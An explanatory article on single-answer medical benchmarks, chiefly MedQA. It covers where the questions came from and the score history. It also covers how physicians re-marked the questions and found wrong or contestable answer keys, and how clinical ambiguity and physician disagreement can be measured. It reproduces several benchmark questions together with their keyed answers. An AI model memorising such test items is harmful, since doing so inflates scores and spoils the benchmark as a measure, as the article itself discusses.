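# Single-answer medical benchmarks such as MedQA and the problem of clinical ambiguity

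## What is MedQA, and why does each question have one correct answer?

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice medical questions that researchers use as a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing language models (the AI systems behind chatbots). Most of its US questions open with a vignette, a short description of a patient, and end with four options. The answer key lists exactly one option as correct, and a model's score is the share of questions on which it picks that option. Developers have made MedQA one of the standard ways to demonstrate a model's medical knowledge. However, physicians often disagree about what a patient has or what to do next, and in those cases a key with only one correct option can mark a defensible answer as wrong.

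*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) includes a full question that shows the format. A 20-year-old woman has had heavy periods for years. She has bruised easily for as long as she can remember, and so has her mother. Her physical examination is unremarkable. Her platelet count is 200,000 per cubic millimetre, her prothrombin time (PT) is 12 seconds and her partial thromboplastin time (PTT) is 43 seconds. PT and PTT measure how long blood takes to clot through different sets of clotting factors. The question itself, called the lead-in, is which of the following is the most likely cause of her symptoms. The options are hemophilia A, lupus anticoagulant, protein C deficiency and von Willebrand disease.

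The correct answer is von Willebrand disease, which a candidate can reach mostly by elimination. The platelet count is normal, so a shortage of platelets does not explain the bleeding. Lupus anticoagulant can lengthen the PTT, but it and protein C deficiency typically cause clots. Hemophilia A causes bleeding with a long PTT and a normal PT, but it is X-linked and mostly affects men. Von Willebrand disease is the most common inherited bleeding disorder and fits the patient's periods, her bruising and her mother's history.

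The correct answer is only the "most likely" diagnosis. Nothing in the vignette proves it, and in a clinic the physician would measure von Willebrand factor before settling on it. The vignette also gives no normal range for the PTT. A web page that Saab and colleagues print alongside the question lists 30 to 40 seconds for one version of the test and 60 to 70 for another, so 43 seconds is slightly long by the first range and short by the second. The missing range hardly matters here, because many people with von Willebrand disease have a normal PTT and no other option fits better, but a similar omission could change the answer to another question.

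### Where the questions came from

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced MedQA in *What Disease does this Patient Have* to test whether a program could search medical textbooks and reason from what it found. They gathered 12,723 questions in English for the United States, 34,251 from mainland China and 14,123 from Taiwan. Developers who quote a MedQA score today nearly always mean the US part, which many call MedQA (USMLE) after the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the series of exams physicians must pass for a licence. Jin and colleagues removed duplicates and split the US part at random into 10,178 questions for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for the final test. In a sample of 100 US questions, 98 described a patient and asked for a diagnosis, a treatment, a mechanism or the like. In the mainland Chinese sample only 25 did so, and the rest asked for a single fact.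 The US part therefore leaves the most room for clinical judgement and for disagreement about it.

MedQA's US questions have four options partly because of copyright. To stay within fair use, Jin and colleagues shuffled each question's options and deleted one wrong option at random, though some examples in their paper still show five. The deletion cannot make a correct answer key wrong, but on a five-option question it raises the expected score for blind guessing from 20% to 25%. If one of the four wrong options was a serious alternative to the keyed answer, it had a one-in-four chance of being deleted.

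Later sources give conflicting accounts of where the questions came from. Vals AI's *MedQA*, a results page from a company that tests language models, describes them as taken from the USMLE itself, whereas Saab and colleagues call them "USMLE style". The original paper supports both descriptions. In the main text, Jin and colleagues refer to "both real exams and mock tests". In the appendix, they report scraping the US questions from Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, three websites that help students prepare for the exam. They downloaded papers from an official examination site only for Taiwan. The appendix is more specific, so it is probably the better guide. The US questions are best understood as question-bank items that imitate the licensing exam, and Jin and colleagues do not mark which of them, if any, appeared in a real one.

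Researchers often report results on MedQA alongside two other datasets, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. MedMCQA has about 194,000 four-option questions from Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams. Each PubMedQA item pairs the question a research paper studied with the paper's abstract, and the answer is "yes", "no" or "maybe", based on the abstract.

### Why examiners want a single best answer

The single-best-answer format is much older than language models, and examiners have good reasons for it. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which runs the USMLE jointly with the Federation of State Medical Boards, sets out these reasons in its *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021). The guide divides multiple-choice questions into two families. In a true-false question, the candidate marks every true option. In a single-best-answer question, the candidate marks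 only the most accurate option, and all others count as wrong.

Billings and colleagues advise against true-false questions. Few statements in medicine are wholly true or wholly false, so the candidate has to guess where the writer drew the line, and reviewers often end up changing the answer key. A single-best-answer question doesn't need that line. It requires instead that the options fall on one scale, from least to most likely, and that experts agree on the most likely one. The guide's example is a man whose limbs have grown weaker over four days, ten days after a respiratory infection, and who has lost his tendon reflexes. The correct answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, an attack by the immune system on the nerves. Polio and myasthenia gravis are among the other options, and Billings and colleagues stress that these are "not wholly wrong". Experts would call them somewhat likely, but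 less likely than Guillain-Barré.

A textbook case of Guillain-Barré syndrome easily meets that requirement. Everything else in a single-answer score depends on the assumption that the questions meet it.

The single-answer format has large practical advantages. Billings and colleagues say a reproducible score typically requires 100 or more questions, because a short test samples too little of medicine. Candidates can answer that many only if each question takes a minute or two, and examiners need machines to mark them, since the USMLE program gave about 140,000 exams in 2008 alone. Researchers who test language models can use a script to check 1,273 answers against the key in a moment, without paying physicians to grade them or arguing about the grades.

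Examiners also test each question before it counts toward a score. According to *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2009), physicians write the questions, and a committee hears each one read aloud and accepts, rewrites or deletes it. The program then includes the accepted questions in live exams as unscored items, and at least 200 examinees answer each one. Staff compute the question's difficulty, the share of examinees who choose the key, which must generally be between 30% and 97%. They also compute its discrimination, which is positive when examinees who do well on the whole exam choose the key more often than those who do badly.

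A hypothetical example shows how this catches a question with two good answers. Suppose 85 of the 100 strongest candidates choose the key, as do 45 of the 100 weakest. Difficulty is 65%, the strong candidates lead by 40 points, and the question passes. Now suppose a second option is just as defensible, and the strong candidates split between the two. Only 48 of them choose the key, compared with 50 of the weak candidates, many of whom are guessing. Difficulty is 49%, still well within the limits, but the question fails because the strong candidates do no better than the weak ones. *Trusting Your Test Results*, a guide for medical educators, offers a simpler warning sign, which is a wrong option chosen by nearly as many examinees as the key.

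After the trial, a second committee reviews the question and its statistics, and a committee reviews it again every three years while it stays in use. NBME (2026) still describes a similar process, with more than 400 experts, an unscored trial and regular checks against current guidelines.

These safeguards can miss disagreement among experienced specialists, because the trial only detects splits among examinees, most of whom have recently learned the same answer from the same books. More importantly, examiners try to remove the questions that divide good candidates. This is fair for a licensing exam, since nobody should fail for choosing the other reasonable option, but it means that a high score on MedQA is little evidence of how well a model handles such cases.

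Scraping preserves only part of this. MedQA's US questions keep the long vignette, the focused lead-in and the plausible wrong options, along with the benefit of any checking the websites did. AMBOSS describes using difficulty and discrimination statistics on its own questions, so some items may have passed a filter similar to the official one. But those statistics were calculated for questions with all their original options, and MedQA has removed one from each.

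MedQA has no equivalent of the three-yearly review. If a guideline changes, a website can correct its answer key right away, but the copy of the question in MedQA stays as it was in 2020. The USMLE program also encourages its writers to attach photographs, heart tracings and scans, and a question-bank item in the same style may depend on one, but MedQA contains only text.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

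MedQA was hard for computer systems when it appeared. Random guessing gives 25%. On the US test questions, the best search-engine method that Jin and colleagues built scored 36.1%, and their best neural network, a version of the language model BERT trained on biomedical papers, scored 36.7%. They published no human score for comparison because, they said, examinees vary too much, with the best students earning almost full marks and the weakest failing.

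Google's Med-PaLM scored about 67% on MedQA at the end of 2022, and Med-PaLM 2 scored about 86.5% in 2023. By then, developers were describing performance as expert-level. GPT-4 scored 90.2% with an elaborate prompting method called Medprompt. Saab and colleagues then reported 91.1% for Med-Gemini, a medical version of Google's Gemini. Their system answered each question several times and searched the web when its answers conflicted. Without the search, it scored 87.2%.

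By 16 April 2026, OpenAI's o1 led the Vals AI ranking with 96.52%, and the top nine models were within half a percentage point of one another. Vals AI called the test saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models, and stopped running it on new ones. These figures are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones, because Vals AI drew 2,000 questions at random from MedQA. That is more than the test set contains, so at least 727 must have come from the training and development sets. Vals AI also ran versions of each question with racial stereotypes inserted. The whole dataset has been public since 2020, so any recent model may have been trained on the questions and their answers.

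EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a higher figure, from a study in *Nature Medicine*. Gemini answered 97.4% of the licensing-exam questions correctly, while two products built for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI assistant, scored 89.6% and 88.4%. A model scoring near 100% misses about three or four questions in a hundred, and physicians who have re-read MedQA find at least that many questions wrong or doubtful in some way.

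### Clinical ambiguity and its sources

Clinical ambiguity means that the available information leaves more than one diagnosis or action medically defensible. The options may still fall on a scale, in the NBME guide's terms, but competent physicians disagree about which is best.

Sometimes a vignette leaves out a fact that would settle the question. It may mention a rash without describing it, or refer to a scan that the reader cannot see. Physicians then make different assumptions about what is missing.

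In other cases, all the information is available but does not settle the diagnosis. For example, when a patient has a fever, a cough and a patch on the chest X-ray, routine tests often cannot distinguish bacterial from viral pneumonia. Two physicians who read the same results correctly may favor different diagnoses, and each may be only slightly more confident in one than in the other.

Physicians can also agree on the diagnosis and differ on what to do. For uncomplicated appendicitis, both surgery and antibiotics are defensible. Antibiotics spare many patients an operation, but a substantial share of patients who take them have surgery later. The choice depends on how the patient weighs those prospects, which a vignette rarely mentions. This problem arises more often in questions that ask for the "best next step" than in those that ask for the most likely diagnosis.

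Finally, practice varies by place and date. Jin and colleagues print a question about a 67-year-old man who has smoked a pack a day since he was 20 and is seeing a new physician. He feels well apart from a mild cough and frequent urination, and his last colonoscopy, four years ago, was normal. The examinee must choose which test is indicated now. The answer marked correct is an abdominal ultrasound, and the other options include a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a marker of prostate cancer. Jin and colleagues justify the ultrasound by the man's age and the lack of information about his abdomen. The more likely reason is a US recommendation that men aged 65 to 75 who have ever smoked have one scan for a swollen aorta. Britain invites all men for that scan at about 65, whether or not they smoke, so a British physician might assume he had already had it. US advice on the PSA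 test has also changed. The task force that issues such recommendations advised against routine PSA screening in 2012, and in 2018 it left the decision to men aged 55 to 69 and their physicians. The ultrasound may well be the best answer under all of these rules, but how much better it is than the next-best option depends on the year and the country, which MedQA doesn't record.

Experts can also disagree because a question is badly written. Billings and colleagues give the example of a question about which findings are "associated with" ventricular septal defects (holes between the lower chambers of the heart) in children. Experts answer differently because each imagines a different child, older or younger, treated or untreated. In another of their examples, test-takers must pick the true statement about pseudogout, a joint disease, from options about heredity, pain, sex and treatment that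 no one could rank on a single scale. A useful check is whether an editor could end the disagreement by asking a clearer question about the same patient, which no editor could do in the pneumonia and appendicitis cases.

Missing information is hard to classify because it is a repairable defect in a benchmark, as when a photograph is lost, but a normal part of clinical work, where physicians have to act on what they have. A label error is a separate problem, in which the answer key is wrong and physicians who look at the question carefully would agree that it is.

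### Measuring how far physicians agree

Anyone who wants to know how ambiguous a set of cases is has to ask several physicians to judge each one and then measure their agreement. The obvious measure, the percentage of cases on which they agree, is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that the raters show with the disagreement that would arise if someone dealt out the same answers at random:

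alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. A negative value means that the raters disagree more than chance would produce.

Suppose two physicians read ten vignettes and triage each patient, deciding how urgently the patient needs care and where. To keep the example simple, they choose only between hospital and home. Both choose home on seven vignettes and hospital on one, and they disagree on the other two, so the observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20. Their 20 answers are 16 for home and 4 for hospital. The chance that two answers drawn at random from those 20 differ is (2 × 16 × 4) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.34. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.41.

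Had the cases been more evenly mixed, the same 80% agreement would have meant more:

| Both choose home | Both choose hospital | Disagree | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 80% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.62 |

In the first row, the physicians would often have agreed just by saying "home" most of the time. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions down to about 0.67, so both rows fall short. The measure also works with more than two raters, with skipped cases, and with ordered answers, where confusing "today" with "tomorrow" can count as a smaller disagreement than confusing "ambulance" with "stay home".

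Saab and colleagues had physicians re-read the MedQA test questions and reported the physicians' agreement as plain percentages, mostly around 90%, not corrected for chance. For a judgement such as whether a question lacks information, where the usual answer is no, much of that agreement would occur by chance.

Readers cannot tell from alpha why raters differ. Alpha is the same whether two physicians send the same patient to different places because they filled a gap in the vignette differently, because they follow different national guidelines, or because one of them made a mistake.

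## How many MedQA questions have a wrong or contestable answer key?

When physicians re-marked the whole MedQA test set, they unanimously rejected the answer key on about 3% of the questions. They faulted about 4.5% more because information was missing or several options were acceptable. These are low estimates, since a question counted only when every physician on a committee found the same fault with it. The published agreement figures imply that on between 19% and 37% of the questions, at least one physician in three still rejected the key after seeing it.

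### How physicians re-marked the test

Saab and colleagues relabelled the MedQA test set because some questions referred to missing figures or lab results and some answer keys might be out of date. They recruited 18 primary care physicians from the United States and collected at least three independent ratings for each of the 1,273 questions. The physicians took 255 seconds per question on average, which adds up to at least 270 hours, or about 15 hours each. Saab and colleagues neither told the physicians to consult reference material nor checked whether they did.

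Physicians rated each question in two steps. In the first, they saw the question and its four options without the answer key. They said whether any option was appropriate and ticked all that seemed right. They then said whether the question referred to something missing and, if so, whether having it might change the answer. In the second step, they saw the key and said whether it changed their earlier answer. If it did, they ticked the options again.

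The order matters because a physician who already knows the official answer may not notice that the question depends on a missing X-ray. The judgement about label errors had to come second because a physician can only reject the official answer after seeing it. Saab and colleagues counted a label error when a physician's final answer left out the official answer, and counted a question as ambiguous when the final answer included more than one option.

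### Committees of three

Physicians do not always agree on whether a question is faulty, so the verdict can depend on which three judge it. To account for this, Saab and colleagues used bootstrapping, which means resampling the data repeatedly to see how much a result varies. For each question, they randomly drew a committee of three from the physicians who had rated it, with replacement, so the same physician could fill two or all three seats. They then took the committee's vote and repeated the process 1,000 times.

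This makes "unanimous" a slightly misleading word. If one physician of three faults a question, that physician fills every seat in 1 draw out of 27, and the committee is "unanimous" although two of the three real raters saw no fault. For a question with exactly three raters, the chances are:

| Raters who fault the question | Chance of a unanimous vote against it | Chance of a majority vote against it |
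|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 4% | 26% |
| 2 of 3 | 30% | 74% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |

The published percentages are averages over the 1,000 rounds. Under unanimous voting, 3.8% of the test's 1,273 questions lacked information (about 48 questions), 2.9% had label errors (about 37) and another 0.7% were ambiguous (about 9), for a total of 7.4%.

The unanimity rule leaves out questions on which only some of the physicians rejected the key, but the agreement figures show roughly how many there were. On label errors, 87.6% of individual ratings matched the unanimous verdict. A rater can hardly disagree with a unanimous vote against the key, so nearly all of the other 12.4% must have come from physicians who rejected the key while a colleague accepted it. With three ratings per question, those dissents fall on 37% of the questions if no question has more than one, and on 19% if they always come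 in pairs. Some of the dissenters were surely wrong, since they were generalists who spent about four minutes on questions from every specialty, but a key that one physician in three rejects is still contestable in the ordinary sense.

### What filtering did to the score

Removing the questions that failed the unanimous vote raised Med-Gemini's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. That deviation reflects variation in which physicians sat on the committees, but not in which questions were on the test. Majority voting raised accuracy further, to 92.9%, but discarded up to 20.9% of the questions, or about 266.

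The gain is small because most of Med-Gemini's mistakes were on questions that passed the vote. At 91.1% accuracy, the model missed about 113 questions, and only about 16 of those were among the questions that unanimous physician committees removed as unfit for use. It made mistakes about twice as often on the removed questions as on the whole test, which is why Saab and colleagues call its errors there disproportionate. But it still matched the answer key on roughly four-fifths of the removed questions.

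A model could do that in several ways. The text may contain enough information to answer the question without a missing picture. This is consistent with the scores, since removing the questions with missing information did not change accuracy significantly. Removing label errors had the largest effect. Med-Gemini's developers had also trained it on MedQA's training questions, so it could have learned which answers question writers tend to want, and its web searches may have found pages about the test questions. The physicians may also have been wrong to dispute the key.

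### Why did physicians agree more after seeing the key?

Saab and colleagues also measured how far the options two physicians chose for the same question overlapped. The average overlap was about 50% before the physicians saw the key and about 75% afterwards. A 50% overlap is hard to reconcile with the finding that only 0.7% of the questions are ambiguous.

Part of the reason is that a question counted as ambiguous only if individual physicians each ticked several options. In the appendicitis example, surgery is the key and antibiotics are the other defensible option. Suppose two physicians choose surgery and a third chooses antibiotics. If the third keeps that answer after seeing the key, it counts as a vote for a label error. If the third switches to surgery, the final answers show no disagreement. The third votes for ambiguity only by ticking both options, and even then the other two would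 normally have to do the same before a committee called the question ambiguous. Real ambiguity can therefore go uncounted or be counted as a label error.

The lead-in also discourages physicians from marking two options, because most of the questions ask for the "best" or "most likely" one. A physician who considers two treatments reasonable can still follow that instruction by choosing one.

The jump from 50% to 75% may have happened because the physicians had made mistakes and seeing the key reminded them of something they had forgotten. This is plausible for generalists answering questions on every specialty. If each physician picked the keyed answer 68% of the time and spread the mistakes evenly over the other three options, two physicians would agree on about half the questions, even if none were ambiguous.

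Deference to the answer key would look the same in the data. The physicians were told which answer the question bank considered correct, then asked whether their own answer had changed. Someone who was unsure, or who had 50 more questions to get through, could easily have just agreed with the key.

The physicians may also have disagreed because more than one option was defensible, and then used the key to choose between them. The number of options they selected gives this some support. On the questions left after majority votes removed those with missing information or label errors, physicians selected an average of 1.065 options before seeing the key and 1.119 afterwards. Correcting a mistake by replacing one answer with another wouldn't change the average, but adding the key's answer while keeping the original would raise it, and this happened on net about 5 times per 100 ratings.

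Far more physicians than that seem to have moved to the key. The figures on label errors imply that about 68% of ratings included the key beforehand and 85% to 88% did afterwards, so nearly 20 ratings in 100 changed to include it, and most of those physicians dropped their first answer. This rough estimate combines figures from slightly different sets of questions. It suggests that mistakes and deference together explain more of the increase than physicians openly accepting both answers. But the ratings can't distinguish physicians who dropped a defensible answer because the key was slightly better from those who dropped a bad one.

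The two-step design separates missing information from the other faults fairly well, since physicians reported it before they knew the key. It also identifies keys that physicians are confident enough to reject even after seeing them. It cannot separate corrected mistakes from deference, because the physicians were not asked why they changed their minds and none were shown a deliberately false key. Showing some physicians a wrong option labelled as the key would help distinguish the two. If they moved toward it nearly as often as others moved toward the real key, most of the jump in agreement would be due to deference.

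Physicians disagreed most on the questions that Med-Gemini missed, often even after they had seen the answer key. On those questions, the overlap between physicians was 36% before they saw the key and 55% afterwards, compared with 51% and 78% on the questions the model answered correctly. Hard questions, ambiguous questions and wrong keys would all produce this pattern.

### Clinicians who never saw the key

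In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave clinicians much more time and never showed them the key. The researchers were collecting flawed arguments for research on how people can supervise AI systems, and one of their five datasets consists of 319 five-option MedQA questions. They picked questions that were hard for GPT-4, which had missed 255 of the 319 according to the key. They excluded questions that referred to images and checked that the answers did not appear on the first page of a Google search.

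Two clinicians answered each question. One was a medical resident who answered all 319, and the other came from a pool of nine, most of them general practitioners in Britain. They could search the web and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. The resident matched the answer key on 52.0% of the questions, and the pool members matched it on 50.7% to 58.8%. Neither clinician matched the key on 97 questions (30%).

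Haste does not explain these results, but British training may explain some of them, as Recchia and colleagues point out, since MedQA assumes US practice. However, a surgical resident in the pool who had passed all the US licensing exams matched the key on 57.1% of 35 questions, hardly more than the others. If the two clinicians' misses had been independent, both would have missed the key on about 22% of the questions. Both actually missed it on 30%, which means that they missed some questions for a shared reason, such as a wrong key, a hard problem, a defensible alternative answer or the same bad advice.

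GPT-4 may have misled the clinicians, because they read its long explanation of its answer, and that answer usually contradicted the key. Before the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told them that the model did poorly on this set. The resident's agreement with the model fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, and agreement with the key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The pool's answers hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because the questions before and after the warning were different, but it suggests that at least one careful clinician deferred to a suggested answer, and clinicians would probably defer more to an official key than to a chatbot.

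None of this gives an error rate for MedQA as a whole. Choosing questions that a good model "misses" also selects for wrong keys, because a right answer to a miskeyed question counts as a miss. Recchia and colleagues marked the 97 questions as unreliable and reported their results on the other 222.

### Reviewers who judged the questions directly

For *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) had one practicing physician read samples from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and CareQA, another set of healthcare exam questions. They give examples of faults but no rates. In MedMCQA, many of the faults look like copying errors. One question is about when "Blockers" are indicated, presumably missing the word "beta", and another has the options A, B, C and D with no text. One PubMedQA item, "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center?",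 is not a question. In CareQA, the keyed treatment for a diabetic patient with an infected, dying patch of skin near the anus is surgical drainage. The physician agreed but said the patient should also have antibiotics, so the key is correct but incomplete.

Each of the three MedQA examples is missing something, and the reviewer considered all three unanswerable. The question about a young woman's nails clearly is, because it depends on a missing photograph. The second is less clear. It describes a 63-year-old man with chest pain, an irregular pulse of 136 and a blood pressure of 85/55, but his heart tracing is missing. Many physicians would want to shock his heart back into rhythm urgently on those facts alone, if the options allowed it. The third lacks a study summary, but its text includes the finding that taking HIV treatment reliably was associated with about half the risk of a lymphoma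 in patients with low CD4 counts and no difference in risk in other patients. The task is to explain this pattern. A student of epidemiology could probably answer "effect modification", meaning that the effect differs between groups, without the summary. It was therefore useful for Saab and colleagues to ask whether the missing item would change the answer.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, built a test of 862 questions from eight datasets, keeping only questions that fewer than half of the models they tried answered correctly. One hundred come from MedQA. GPT-4o scores 88.2% on the full MedQA test and 32.2% on that hard subset. Four medical students checked the questions, discussed any that one of them flagged, and dropped those where at least two agreed with the objection. They removed 21 questions, of which 5 had wrong answers,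 5 lacked clinical context and 11 were clinically irrelevant. If the final 862 excludes those 21, the students rejected about 2.4% of the questions they checked.

That is surprisingly few, since about 14% of the questions that Med-Gemini missed failed the unanimous vote of primary care physicians, and a set that most models miss should contain at least as large a share. The students had much less experience and had probably learned from the same kind of material that the questions imitate. They also started from the answer key and had to find a reason to reject it, and reviewers who do this usually report fewer problems than those who have to find an answer themselves, as the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* did.

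### Newer datasets have the problem too

Datasets published after 2020 also contain wrong reference answers. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) has 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 real patients, such as whether a condition is current or past. Software generated the reference answers, and a physician corrected 54 of them. Stinard, an emergency physician, audited 120 of the questions and found that only 44% of the reference answers were fully correct. Two outside physicians reviewed a sample of 100 answers to these questions and put the share of defective references higher, at 61% to 64%.

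Clinical ambiguity was not the main cause. The software took "history of" heart failure to mean that the condition had resolved, but physicians normally use the phrase for a chronic condition that the patient still has. In eight other questions, the reference assigned the patient a disease that the record attributed to a relative. Where the reference was wrong, physicians judged 59% of the answers correct, so a script that graded against the references would have marked many good answers as errors. Stinard built both the benchmark and a system tested on it, but the outside reviews make it unlikely that the defect rate is one person's harsh judgement. The public test set is still the uncorrected version, and the corrections are due in a later version.

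### What the error rate means for rankings

Each question on the 1,273-question MedQA test is worth 0.08 percentage points. Saab and colleagues reported a new record for Med-Gemini, but it led GPT-4 with Medprompt by only 11 or 12 questions. Their physicians unanimously rejected the answer key on about 37 questions. The paper reports filtered scores only for Med-Gemini, so we can't tell whether it would still lead if both models' scores were filtered the same way.

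Wrong keys can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A matches 1,229 keys and model B matches 1,226, but of the 37 miskeyed questions, A matches the wrong key on 20 and B on 10. Without the miskeyed questions, B leads A by 1,216 to 1,209.

| | All 1,273 questions | Without the 37 miskeyed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| Model B | 96.3% | 98.4% |

Model A leads on the published test only because it matches more of the wrong keys. If both models had matched the same number, correcting the keys would not have changed their order. Label errors therefore distort rankings most when one model has learned the test more closely than another, for instance because it saw more of the questions in training.

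Wrong keys also lower the highest score a model can get through medical knowledge alone. If all 37 keys are wrong, a model that always gives the correct answer scores 97.1% at most. The best scores are already at about that level. To score higher, a model must give some answers that physicians rejected, and those answers are incorrect unless the physicians are wrong.

Chance also adds uncertainty. Even if two models differ on only 3% of the questions, the margin of error on the gap between their scores is about one percentage point. A longer test would shrink that margin but would not reduce the share of wrong keys.

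The order of the answer options can also affect scores. When Warner and colleagues shuffled the options on M-ARC, a difficult 100-question test, Grok 4's best and worst runs differed by 11 points, compared with 2 when the order stayed the same. For GPT-5.1, the gap was 5 points with shuffling and 3 without. The differences should be smaller on MedQA because it has many more questions, but the top nine models in the Vals AI ranking were only half a point apart.

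Flawed questions are less likely to account for large differences in score. Med-PaLM 2 answered about 250 more questions correctly than Med-PaLM, well over twice the 94 that the unanimous committees faulted for any reason.

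## When physicians disagree, is the case ambiguous or is someone wrong?

A physician who rejects an answer key may have found a label error, may be mistaken, or may prefer another defensible option. Suppose six out of ten physicians would operate on a patient with uncomplicated appendicitis, four would give antibiotics, and the key follows the majority. If antibiotics are a mistake for this patient, the key is right, and the four physicians and any model that agrees with them should be marked wrong. If both treatments are defensible, the key is arbitrary, because another ten physicians might have produced the opposite one.

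Physicians might split 6–4 because the case is ambiguous or because some of them are wrong, and we can't tell which from the vote. They also disagree a great deal in ordinary practice.

### Disagreement in ordinary medicine

Pathologists often read the same biopsy differently, even though doctors treat biopsies as conclusive for many diagnoses. In one large study, 115 pathologists from eight US states each read 60 breast biopsies, one slide per patient. They classified each biopsy as benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts), or invasive cancer. Three leading breast pathologists had already read all 240 slides in the study separately. All three agreed on 75% of the slides, and they met to settle the rest.

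The participants matched this reference diagnosis in 75.3% of their 6,900 readings. They matched it 96% of the time for invasive cancer but only 48% of the time for atypia, where 35% of readings were milder than the reference and 17% were more severe. Breast tissue changes gradually from benign to malignant, and pathologists chose where to divide that range into categories, so some slides will always lie near a border. The disagreement may reflect this ambiguity, but it could also come from error, because borderline slides demand the most skill.

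AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary on the US government's patient-safety site, cautions that the researchers deliberately chose difficult specimens. Atypia made up 30% of the slides but accounts for only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice, so overall agreement should be higher in practice than in the study.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) gives a similar example from bone marrow. The diagnosis of myeloma, a blood cancer, depends partly on whether clonal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the sample, and trained pathologists differ over which cells to count. If one counts 9% and another counts 11%, that small difference changes the diagnosis.

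Second opinions show even more disagreement, but it is harder to interpret. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) followed 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred to Mayo Clinic, a US academic hospital. The final diagnosis matched the referring diagnosis in 12% of cases, refined it in 66%, and was distinctly different in 21%. Mayo Clinic describes this as research into the extent of diagnostic error. However, clinicians tend to refer patients who puzzle them, and the hospital could order further tests. Some changed diagnoses must reflect new information, and the referring clinician may have made the best guess available at the time.

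### Disagreement in HealthBench

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to trace disagreement in a medical AI benchmark to its sources. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of health conversations, in which physicians judge whether a model's response meets written criteria. Each case in the study consists of one conversation, one response and one criterion, which physicians mark as met or not met. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, with 34 criteria.

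Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. That is high given that 77% of all judgements were "met", so two judgements drawn at random would differ only about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore a little under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas then split the variation in the judgements into a part due to the physician, a part due to the criterion, and a remainder:

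| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences between physicians account for little of the variation because few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion matters more, since responses meet some criteria far more often than others, but it does little to predict where physicians will disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas found that it explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method.

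They attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case and treat it as noise in physicians' judgement. This overstates the noise because their model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes differences between responses that physicians agree on. For example, if two physicians both pass a good response and both fail a bad one, the difference between the pass and fail judgements counts towards the remainder even though the physicians agree.

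A rough correction based on the alpha value implies that a little under 40% of the variation is common to physicians who judge the same case. The criterion accounts for about 16 points of that, which leaves roughly 20 for agreed differences between responses. Roughly another 60 points are real disagreement about particular cases. The main finding therefore still holds in a weaker form, which is that physicians disagree mostly because they react differently to particular cases, and very little because some are harsher graders.

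It is hard to predict which cases physicians will disagree on. None of the 300 pairs of medical specialties differed significantly in disagreement rate. A model that used features such as response length and wording scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and a model that used the full text did no better than guessing. Physicians agreed more on clearly good and clearly bad responses than on middling ones. This is partly true by definition, because Borgohain and Mariathas used the same votes to measure both quality and disagreement, and a response that every physician passes can't be one they disagree about.

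### Missing context or genuine uncertainty?

Physicians had separately labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation for 8,526 of the cases. Some conversations lacked context or had ambiguous wording, which more information could fix. Others had only genuine medical uncertainty, which would remain even with more information.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases with disagreement |
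|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high for cases with missing context or ambiguous wording as for cases with no uncertainty. The odds for cases with only genuine uncertainty were 1.01 times those for cases with no uncertainty (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). A second set of labels gave a similar result, with physicians disagreeing on 35.3% of cases that lacked enough context and 25.8% of those that had enough.

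Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but that figure understates the effect. If the rate in the bottom row fell to 13.2%, the number of contested cases would drop by nearly a third, from about 1,640 to about 1,130. This assumes that the missing context caused the extra disagreement, which nobody tested by supplying the context.

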